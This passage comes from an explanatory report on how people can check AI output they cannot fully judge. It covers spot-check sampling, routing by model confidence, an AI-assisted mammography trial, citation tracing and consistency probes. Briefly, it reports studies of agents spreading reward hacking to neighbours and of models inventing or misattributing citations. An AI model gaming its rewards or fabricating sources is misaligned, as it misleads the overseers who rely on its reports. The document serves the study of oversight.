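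The formula also assumes that errors occur independently, but this may not hold when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that agents work in teams of 20, and that everyone cheats in 1% of teams and nobody cheats in the rest. A checker who inspects all 300 agents in 15 teams has a 14% chance of finding a cheat. Inspecting one agent from each of 299 teams raises the chance to 95% with almost the same number of inspections.

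Random sampling is worst at catching rare but severe errors, because every output has the same chance of inspection no matter how much damage it could do. Suppose that one of 10,000 code changes would erase a customer database. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that change, and if it doesn't, the batch will look safe. The checker would have to inspect 9,500 changes to have a 95% chance of including the dangerous one.

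Severe failures seem to be a small share of what goes wrong with AI agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, and an automated classifier rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe. If an agent misbehaved in 1% of its runs and 3.4% of those incidents were severe, a checker would need to sample about 9,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a severe one. The reports are unverified, and people may be more likely to report serious incidents than trivial ones, in which case the checker would need an even larger sample.

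### Looking where errors tend to be

A checker who knows where errors tend to occur can find more of them with the same effort. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and there is time to inspect 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 will include about 10 of the errors. If the checker can pick out in advance 1,000 outputs that contain half the errors, that sample will include 50.

Identifying the risky part often takes less knowledge than judging it. A manager who cannot read code can tell a change to the payment system from a change to a help page, and can send the payment change to a reviewer because a mistake there would be expensive. A checker can address the problem of the erased database in the same way, by inspecting every change that touches customer data. Some choices need a specialist, such as deciding which step of an AI-written proof deserves the most suspicion.

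Software companies already choose what to check in this way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that sorts code changes by who or what wrote them, gives them a risk score and has a language model review them. Low-risk changes that pass can go ahead without a human reviewer. Bulk edits made by a fixed script can skip the individual AI review, but those written by AI cannot. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that half required extra human review for high-risk changes. When a change contained a lot of AI-written code, 57% paid more attention to whether it was unnecessarily large or complex. Developers can notice this warning sign before they understand what the code does.

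This approach relies on knowledge of where errors occur, which goes out of date. Mollick found that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors or invented facts, so a checker who still looks mainly for those will find less and less. A checker who inspects only the risky tenth also never learns whether the rest has become worse. With time for 1,000 inspections, a checker could use 700 on the risky part and 300 on a random sample of the rest. They would catch fewer errors of known kinds, but would probably notice if more than 1% of the supposedly safe outputs were wrong.

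### Routing by the model's own uncertainty

In routing, the model attaches a confidence to each answer, people handle the answers below some threshold, and the rest stand without review. Let *r* be the share of answers that go to people, *q* the model's accuracy on those answers and *h* the people's accuracy on them. The gain over deference is

*r*(*h* − *q*).

This is the earlier formula *k*(*c* − *q*), except that people now take over when the model is unsure rather than when they feel confident.

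A model might answer 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly, with 300 of its 500 errors among its 1,000 least confident answers. It would then be right on 70% of those 1,000 questions. If reviewers replaced the model's answers to them with their own and got 80% right, they would add 100 correct answers and raise overall accuracy from 95% to 96%. If they got only 65% right, they would lose 50 correct answers, even if they did very well on ordinary questions. Perfect reviewers could raise accuracy only to 98%, because they would not see the other 200 errors.

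Sending uncertain cases to a person works only if the model's confidence is informative. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers the model gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration lets the checker set the threshold, because a case should go to a person only when the model's confidence is lower than the accuracy that person could achieve on it. The model's confidence also has to differ between the answers it gets right and the ones it gets wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the checker choose which answers to send to a person.

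Checkers must also be right in cases where the model is wrong. Berger and colleagues found that people and AI systems tended to err on the same cases, which reduces the value of a second opinion. Some evidence from scientific reviewing is more encouraging. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, but a human and an AI reviewer did so only 5.1% of the time. Adding a person to one AI reviewer therefore gives a wider variety of criticisms than adding a second AI reviewer. However, two reviewers who notice different problems could still both accept the same wrong answer.

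As models improve, routing can stay useful if it sends fewer cases to people. Suppose a later model gets 99% of 10,000 questions right, and 60 of its 100 errors are among its 1,000 least confident answers. Reviewers would have to get more than 94% of those 1,000 questions right to help. If 40 of the errors are among the 100 least confident answers, reviewers who see only those would need to get more than 60% right. They may manage that, though the gain would be small and the questions would probably be the hardest for them too.

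### Routing in breast cancer screening

In the best real test of routing, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system determined how many radiologists would read it. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the work involved in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

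The system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists saw the score before reading the images. After their own reading, they could turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. For about the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

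| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI support would not make their rate substantially worse.

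Routing alone cannot explain the extra cancers, because it left more than 90% of the examinations with one fewer reader. The scores and marks must have helped the radiologists see more. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists slower to recall women at low risk and quicker to recall women at high risk. In signal detection terms, the software moved the radiologists' threshold, an adjustment that people seldom make well unaided. The increase in cancers found rose from 20% in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial, possibly because the radiologists were learning to use the system.

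The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it does not directly compare the radiologists' decisions with deferring to the software. But the radiologists clearly rejected many of its warnings, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group. If everyone with a score of 10 had been recalled, that would have been 3,800 women. Even if they had included every woman with cancer in the AI-supported group, counting interval cancers, about 3,400 would have been false alarms, compared with the actual 772. A higher cutoff would have produced fewer false alarms, but the published results do not show how many cancers it would have missed.

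The system's confident mistakes are harder to deal with. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara correctly classifies most cancers that screening finds but only about half of interval cancers. In the Swedish trial, one radiologist still read the low-scoring examinations. A program that left them unread would save much more work, but no one would check for cancers that the software had scored as low risk.

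Non-randomized studies in other countries have found similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in a study of 463,094 women in Germany, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it.

### When there is more output than people can read

Mammography has a steady supply of images, but in fields such as software development, AI increases the amount of material to check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. They measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the code goes into use. By April 2026 the company had roughly reached its goal, and about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

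The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, the best available sign of careful reading, fell from 39% to 21%.

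The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have done a nearly fixed amount of careful reading. Multiplying the shares by the volume suggests that commented reviews across the company grew by about two thirds, close to the growth in reviewers, while pull requests without a human comment roughly quadrupled.

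This did not visibly lower quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One explanation is that the lost reviews had been catching little. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and that safer changes may have been more likely to get the AI label. They recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

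Other developers report the same shortage. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% agreed that reading AI-written code line by line could not keep up with how fast it was written, and 51% struggled to spot problems in plausible-looking code. An engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand took three to four times as long as generating it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) compares buying AI licenses without planning for review to adding machines at the start of a production line without adding inspectors at the end.

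Finding each error also takes longer as models improve. If an inspection takes ten minutes and the checker catches 60% of errors, finding one takes a little under three hours on average at an error rate of 10%. At 0.1%, it takes about 278 hours, or seven working weeks, and the checker has to stay attentive throughout. The search is worthwhile only if an error would do a great deal of harm or the checker can choose well enough to skip most of the material. Feigh notes in the Kansas Press Association article that each discovery starts another round of correcting and rechecking, and that people are less likely to fix an error when the fix takes more work.

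Sampling partly solves the other problem Feigh raises, that a checker has no natural place to stop. A checker who wants to know whether the error rate is below 1% can decide beforehand to inspect 299 random items and accept the batch only if all of them are right. To allow for one error, they need 473. They must fix the number in advance, because someone who extends the sample after each disappointing result will eventually accept batches that should have failed. No sample size is enough to check the forty-page review of flood defenses for a single missing study, because an omission is not on any page the checker could draw.

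## Tracing claims to their sources

An editor who has drawn 30 random claims from the review of flood defenses still has to judge them. Many will have a citation, which can make up for some of the knowledge the editor lacks. An editor who has never studied levees doesn't know how often they fail, but can check whether the cited report gives the same figure as the review. This check compares two texts, so it doesn't get harder as the model gets better at hydrology.

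Fully tracing a claim means checking whether the source exists, whether the claim matches it, whether it is reliable, and what the model left out. Suppose the review states that raising levees by a meter halves the risk of flooding, and cites an engineering report. The editor can find the report with a search engine, then read it carefully to find the relevant sentence and notice that it concerns a single river. But the editor would need to know some hydrology to judge whether the engineers' method was sound, or to realize that the review omits two later reports with less impressive results.

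### Whether the source exists

Models that write references from memory often invent them. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% of the references matched no real publication. An invented reference is hard to recognize by eye, because it usually combines real authors, a real journal and a plausible title. But looking up the title usually shows whether the reference exists, no matter how capable the model is or how little the checker knows.

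AI research agents search databases or the web before they answer, and in some fields they now rarely invent references. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, examined 4,863 citations that agents had attached to answers about unsolved questions in biomedicine and found that 0.7% did not lead to a real paper. At that rate, a checker would have to look up 427 random citations to have a 95% chance of finding one that doesn't exist.

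Software can do most of this work. Xu and colleagues ran an automatic checker on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 references, and people confirmed that 739 of them were invalid, so about seven in ten flags were false alarms. Checking the flagged references took 16 people about a month, but without the software they would have had almost 900 times as many to check. The share of papers with an invalid reference rose to 1.61% in 2025, from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years.

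### Whether it says what the model claims

One answer in Jeong's collection stated that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease, and cited a medical paper by its identifier. The identifier worked, but it led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. An AI judge found that 15.9% of the citations to real papers did not support the claim, while a judge from a different model family found 10.6%. A random sample of 18 citations has a 95% chance of including a mismatch at the higher rate, and a sample of 27 does at the lower rate. A checker with half an hour will therefore learn much more from reading a few cited papers than from testing whether hundreds of links work.

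Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar gap in research reports written by 14 models. Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Links that work | Source is on the topic | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
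| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on citations than the versions they replaced, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5. Citations do not seem to improve automatically as models become more capable. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 also lowered the share of supported claims, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. A long report based on hundreds of pages may look more thorough than a short one but need more checking per claim.

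The true shares of supported claims may be higher than these. An AI judge scored the claims and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The software also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, which may not be how the models used citations. All of these models predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, whose citations could be better.

A bad citation doesn't make a claim false. The vaccine figure in Jeong's example was roughly right, and the answer named the correct trial in its text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research systems, each made up of several agents that pass material to one another, and traced unsupported sentences to the agent that introduced the error. In the best system, AI-Q, sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation. About 31% of the errors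 in its final reports were hallucinations, meaning nothing the agent had received fully supported the sentence. In the other errors, the sentence matched the agent's material, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the material itself had no citation. Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the documents behind them, and only 28.5% of its claims had proper support.

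The weakest system, TrajectoryKit, ran on a much smaller model and had support for 7.1% of its claims. Hallucinations made up 95% of its errors, and it repeatedly invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. A failed citation was therefore a much stronger sign of invention in TrajectoryKit's reports than in AI-Q's.

A checker who rejected every claim with a bad citation could have a high false alarm rate. Suppose the citation fails for every false claim but also for 30% of true ones. The ratio *d*/*f* is then about 3.3, so rejecting these claims is worse than accepting everything once more than 77% of the model's claims are true. It is usually better to take a second look when a citation fails than to reject the claim outright. In the vaccine example, this would mean searching for the trial the model named, which might take a minute.

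AI can increasingly do this kind of reading too. Jeong, Onweller and colleagues, and Hirsch and colleagues all relied on AI judges, since people could not have read so many sources in a reasonable time. But the two judges in Jeong's study disagreed about how common mismatches were, and Hirsch and colleagues' method matched human annotators' labels on only 76% of 50 sentences. People can still help by reading the citations on which AI judges disagree, though there will probably be fewer of these as the judges improve.

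### Quotations without a verdict

Hirsch and colleagues also found that copied passages were more reliable than summaries that combined several documents. In AI-Q, passages copied from a single document lost important context only 3.8% of the time. When an agent wrote notes from several sources, 70.8% of the sampled sentences contained an error in content or citation. This suggests that checkers should see the source's own words, though they also have to use them well.

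Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether they do. The researchers compared people with an AI rater on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels. The AI rater, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out short quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the rater's confidence.

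In the first round, 475 people researched the sentences online. Pooling their ratings by majority vote raised their accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, still below the AI rater's 87.7%. The AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, so the researchers could use it to decide whether to rely on the AI or the people for each sentence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people's majority vote.

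Sending only those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain matches the formula *r*(*h* − *q*), because people handled 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them, which adds about 1.6 points. The researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then gave different parts of the AI rater's work to separate groups of about 72 people each. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% follows from the other published figures.

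| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Quotations alone helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who saw only quotations had to draw their own conclusions, and the quotations may have been useful even when the AI had misread them. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts mostly followed them. This helped when the AI was right but led to over-reliance, meaning that people did worse with the AI's help than alone when it was wrong.

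People over-relied on the AI despite warnings in several places on the screen that its work could be misleading. In a separate test, a bonus for accurate ratings did not significantly improve accuracy with or without help, so lack of effort was probably not the main problem. Two other displays made no significant difference. People were 68.7% accurate with search results that had no selected quotations, and 64.9% accurate with a pair of AI write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts. Together, the write-ups were twice as long as the next longest display, and people may have ignored them.

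Checkers did best with quotations alone partly because routing had already picked out sentences on which the AI was often wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts lowered their accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by about 7 points when the AI was right. If checkers' accuracy in each case stayed the same, showing all three would be better than showing only quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, accepting the AI's verdict would beat both. Showing an individual checker the verdict and still asking them to decide would therefore make sense only in the narrow range between those figures.

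The researchers repeated the quotation display with 264 people, which gave them enough ratings to take majority votes. Those votes were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Routing combined with quotations reached 91.3% accuracy overall, 3.6 percentage points better than accepting every AI verdict. But people from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

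Practice seems to have helped a great deal. In the last round, people from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences without help, up from 75.1% in the first, though less accurate people may also have stopped taking part. Quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made people significantly less accurate than no help. Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% with unaided people. But the AI rater stayed the same throughout, whereas outside an experiment people would be compared with successively better models.

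### Looking for support and testing a claim

Looking things up can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The topics were again law, surgery and Lojban, but this time participants could look things up, and the answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions.

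For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and estimated again. Half also saw six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into.

At 20 minutes a question, participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research in total. Their answers were 74% accurate without the suggestions and 73% accurate with them, while accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have given 75% accuracy.

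Their research had some value, because their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right. But their confidence still rose on average when the answer was wrong. One participant in this position reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and believe information that fits what one already thinks.

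To test an answer, a checker has to ask what would make it wrong. Suppose GPT-4's answer is that a court would admit a secondhand statement as evidence because of a certain legal exception. Confirming that the exception exists does little to show that the answer is right, because the exception exists whether or not GPT-4 applied it correctly. If the exception applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, for example, the checker should find out whether the speaker in the question is available.

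If the checker looks for such a problem and finds none, this is evidence for the answer only to the extent that the search would have found a problem if there was one. Suppose that 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that GPT-4 is right rises from 75% to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 81%.

If a search that exposes 90% of wrong answers finds no error, it is justified to raise confidence in the answer from 75% to 97%. So it is reasonable to become somewhat more confident after finding nothing, even if the answer later turns out to be wrong. But someone who weighs the evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers, because the errors they do find should lower their confidence a lot. In the example where the search exposes 30% of wrong answers, average confidence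 in the wrong answers would fall from 75% to 57%.

The participants' average confidence rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to searches that found nothing. Or the online sources may have been misleading on these questions, since whatever misled GPT-4 could also mislead a person.

GPT-4's suggestions did not solve the problem. For the questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. A model that has missed an error may not be good at identifying where it is. Participants also used the suggestions to look for support for the AI's answer. One described researching each suggestion to see whether the result agreed with that answer.

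### Why the two studies came out differently

The sentences that Jain and colleagues used were mostly easier to trace. A typical one stated that certain nutrients act as fertilizers for algae, which many web pages confirm directly. People usually spent less than five minutes on each sentence. Recchia and colleagues took their questions from specialist material that they had either written themselves or modified so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the exact wording. A participant who found the right legal rule still had to apply it to an unfamiliar case, which takes some of the knowledge that participants lacked.

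The people who did best in the DeepMind study also saw quotations without the AI's verdict, while everyone in the other experiment read GPT-4's answer before starting their research. Checkers may therefore do better if they read the cited passage before the model's account of it. Neither study tested this directly, because neither varied the order in which people saw the same material.

When people in the DeepMind study rated every sentence instead of only the uncertain ones, they did not outperform the AI rater, even with its help. People did better than deferring to the AI only when routing limited them to cases where the AI was weak. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants checked everything, and the research they did was no improvement on deferring to the AI either.

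### Reliability and omissions

A source can exist and contain the words a model attributes to it, but still be poor evidence. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1980 medical letter which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. The letter has been cited more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. Much opioid addiction develops at home, but a 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients.

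Anyone who opened the letter could see that it was about hospital patients, but a reader would need to know something about how people become addicted to realize how much this matters. A non-expert who traces a claim to its source can therefore learn the limits of the evidence, but not necessarily how important they are. The non-expert can still ask a specialist a precise question, such as whether results from hospital patients apply to people taking the drugs at home. Answering it takes much less of the specialist's time than checking the whole argument.

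Agreement among sources can also mislead, because authors sometimes copy citations from one another without reading the original. Xu and colleagues found the same faulty reference in as many as 16 papers. When a model cites ten papers for a claim, all ten may repeat one result. A careful reader can often discover this by following each paper's citations back to the original data, but checking a single claim this way could take an afternoon.

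Omissions are harder to catch because there is no citation to follow. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had ten scientists and engineers each question an AI system about three of their own papers. Without prompting, eight noticed an answer that missed the main point, and four noticed one that ignored an entire relevant section. Only one pointed out that an answer had ignored a whole paper, and nobody pointed out missing events in a timeline. When the researchers then gave them a checklist of possible errors, two experts reported ignored papers and one reported a gap in a timeline.

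The study did not establish how many of each error the experts could have found, so these numbers are not detection rates. Only three of each expert's twelve questions involved more than one paper, so there were fewer chances for an answer to ignore one. The experts were also judging answers about their own papers, an advantage few checkers will have. One of them worried that readers who did not know the papers would be unable to tell that something important was missing.

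The editor of the flood review can check for some omissions without being a hydrologist, by searching for studies that reach the opposite conclusion and seeing whether the review cites them. If the review omits a large recent study that found no benefit from higher levees, that is a serious problem. But if the editor finds no such study, the review could still be incomplete, because someone new to hydrology may not know which terms to search for.

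### How often people open the source

Most checkers don't trace claims unless something prompts them to. Only one of the ten experts in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues noticed invented citation details without help, and only because the system had made mistakes in the expert's own name. More of them noticed when given a checklist, though the paper's table gives eight experts and its text names five. They knew the papers equally well both times, so they had missed the errors because they had no reason to look. A checklist like this takes little work to make and could remain useful with better models, as long as it lists the kinds of errors those models still make.

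Xu and colleagues received 94 valid responses to a survey of researchers' habits. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers of other people's papers, 76.7% did not thoroughly check references, and 80% had never suspected that a submission contained a fake one. Among 75 researchers who used AI tools, 17.3% cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, even though 41.3% of the group said they encountered invented citations often or very often. Survey respondents tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so they may check even less than they reported.

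Lack of time is the most common obstacle to checking citations. Fang and colleagues surveyed 203 researchers who had reviewed papers, mainly in AI and human-computer interaction, and 87.7% said they were short of time. Finding the exact passage was a problem for 63.1%, unfamiliarity with the field for 43.3%, and access to the cited paper for 40.4%. Fewer than 5% of the people invited took part, and those who did may care more about citations than most reviewers.

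In interviews, reviewers said they concentrated on the citations behind a paper's central claims. One estimated that only three to five out of a hundred citations might matter. This is a sensible way to spot-check, but it depends on recognizing which claims are central. Reviewers tended to skip background statements that seemed reasonable or fit what they already knew, so they could easily miss an error that matches a common belief, such as the idea that opioids are rarely addictive.

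Fang and colleagues asked reviewers what tools would help them. The most common request, from 35.5%, was for a tool that finds the exact supporting passage in the cited source. Such a tool would resemble the display of quotations that worked best for inexperienced checkers in the DeepMind study, and it would spare reviewers work that takes time but little judgment. Fewer reviewers, 18.7%, asked for help deciding whether the passage supports the claim.

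## Probing for contradictions

Source tracing needs a document to compare a claim with. If a model gives a levee a 20% chance of failing before 2050, there may be no document containing that figure, and nobody will know the outcome for years. But the checker can also ask for the chance that the levee will last until 2050. If the answer is 60%, the two figures add up to 80% instead of 100%, so even a checker who knows nothing about levees can tell that at least one of them is wrong.

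### What a contradiction proves

Consider a model that gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite. If the evidence supports 55% for the event, it supports 45% for the opposite, and both of the model's answers are 5 points too high. Any other correct figure would make one answer better and the other worse, so at least one of them must be off by 5 points or more. In general, if a model gives probability *a* to an event and *b* to its opposite, the larger of the two errors is at least

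|*a* + *b* − 1|/2.

If exactly one of *n* outcomes must happen, their probabilities should sum to 100%. When they don't, at least one is wrong by at least the gap divided by *n*. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) collected forecasts from separate components of AI agents. When forecasting which party would win New York's 2026 election for governor, they gave the three outcomes probabilities of 83%, 26% and 24%. These sum to about 133%, so at least one was off by 11 points or more.

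A model that gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 40% chance that it won't passes the test, but if the evidence supports only 5% for the event, both answers are off by 55 points. A contradiction shows the minimum size of the error, but consistent answers can still be wrong by a large amount.

### Kinds of probe

The same levee can illustrate the main types of probe:

| Probe | Questions | What must hold |
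|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will the levee fail before 2050? Will it last until 2050? | The probabilities add up to 100% |
| Rewording | The first question in two different phrasings | The answers match |
| Symmetry | Which of two towns is at greater risk, with the towns listed in either order? | The model picks the same town |
| Monotonic change | Will it fail before 2040? Before 2050? | The second probability is at least as high |
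| Conditional probability | How likely is a major storm? How likely is failure with one, and without one? | The weighted average equals the overall chance of failure |

The last probe takes some arithmetic. If the model puts the chance of a major storm at 30%, and the chance of failure at 40% with a storm and 10% without one, the overall chance of failure should be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%. A direct estimate of 35% would contradict the model's other three estimates.

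These rules follow from logic, since a levee that fails before 2040 has also failed before 2050. Rules about the world are riskier. For example, a higher levee on one bank can push water onto the other, so higher levees don't always mean less flooding. A checker who didn't know this might flag a correct answer as a contradiction.

It is best to ask each question in a new conversation, because a model can easily match an earlier answer in the same conversation. Questioning a model for longer is a different technique, and in Bowman's data it was associated with lower accuracy on the exam questions.

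### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such probes as a way to find mistakes in systems that people cannot grade. They began with chess, where programs already play far better than any human. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Some changes to a position should leave the rating the same, but often did not:

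| Change | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move the program had recommended. An amateur could see that one of these estimates was badly wrong.

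Stronger play reduced the failures, but eight times as much search per position cut their number by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues scored each forecasting contradiction from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the score exceeded 0.2, which for negation means that the probabilities given to an event and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

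| Probe | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonic change | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that the chance of a storm times the chance of failure given a storm equal the chance of failure times the chance of a storm given failure, because each product is the chance that both happen. GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor on the simpler probes but only slightly better on the Bayes' rule probe. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large contradictions on the rewording probe.

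The legal tests included bail decisions by GPT-3.5 Turbo for 1,560 suspects. The researchers made each suspect's criminal record better or worse while leaving the other details alone. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it when the record was made worse. A checker can see that these decisions contradict each other without knowing the correct one.

As with spot-checks, choosing where to look made a large difference in another test, which used a smaller model that predicted violations of human rights law. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact that carried the most weight inside the model flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

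### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the method to ten rules. They counted a contradiction as a failure if it was at least as serious as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation rule on 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting websites and 52% of pairs based on news articles.

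The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy on events that had already happened, measuring accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, with overall correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the measure and the questions. Consistency on the conditional probability rule correlated most strongly with accuracy, at 0.69 to 0.92. Consistency on the negation rule was an unreliable predictor, and on the news questions, forecasters who did better on it were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The study covered few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that consistency improves accuracy.

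When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy a rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but not reliably more consistent on others or more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) illustrate why in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, because a win by five points is also a win by at least one. Setting both figures to 45% removes the contradiction. This brings both closer to the truth if the correct figures are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it changes the first figure, which was already right.

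Yuan and colleagues tested this on forecasts by GPT-5.1. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Having a language model reconcile them without special training also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4.0% worse. The best method was to train a small model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together. It left some contradictions but improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. So to make good use of a contradiction, someone has to work out which answer has weaker support.

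### How often recent models fail

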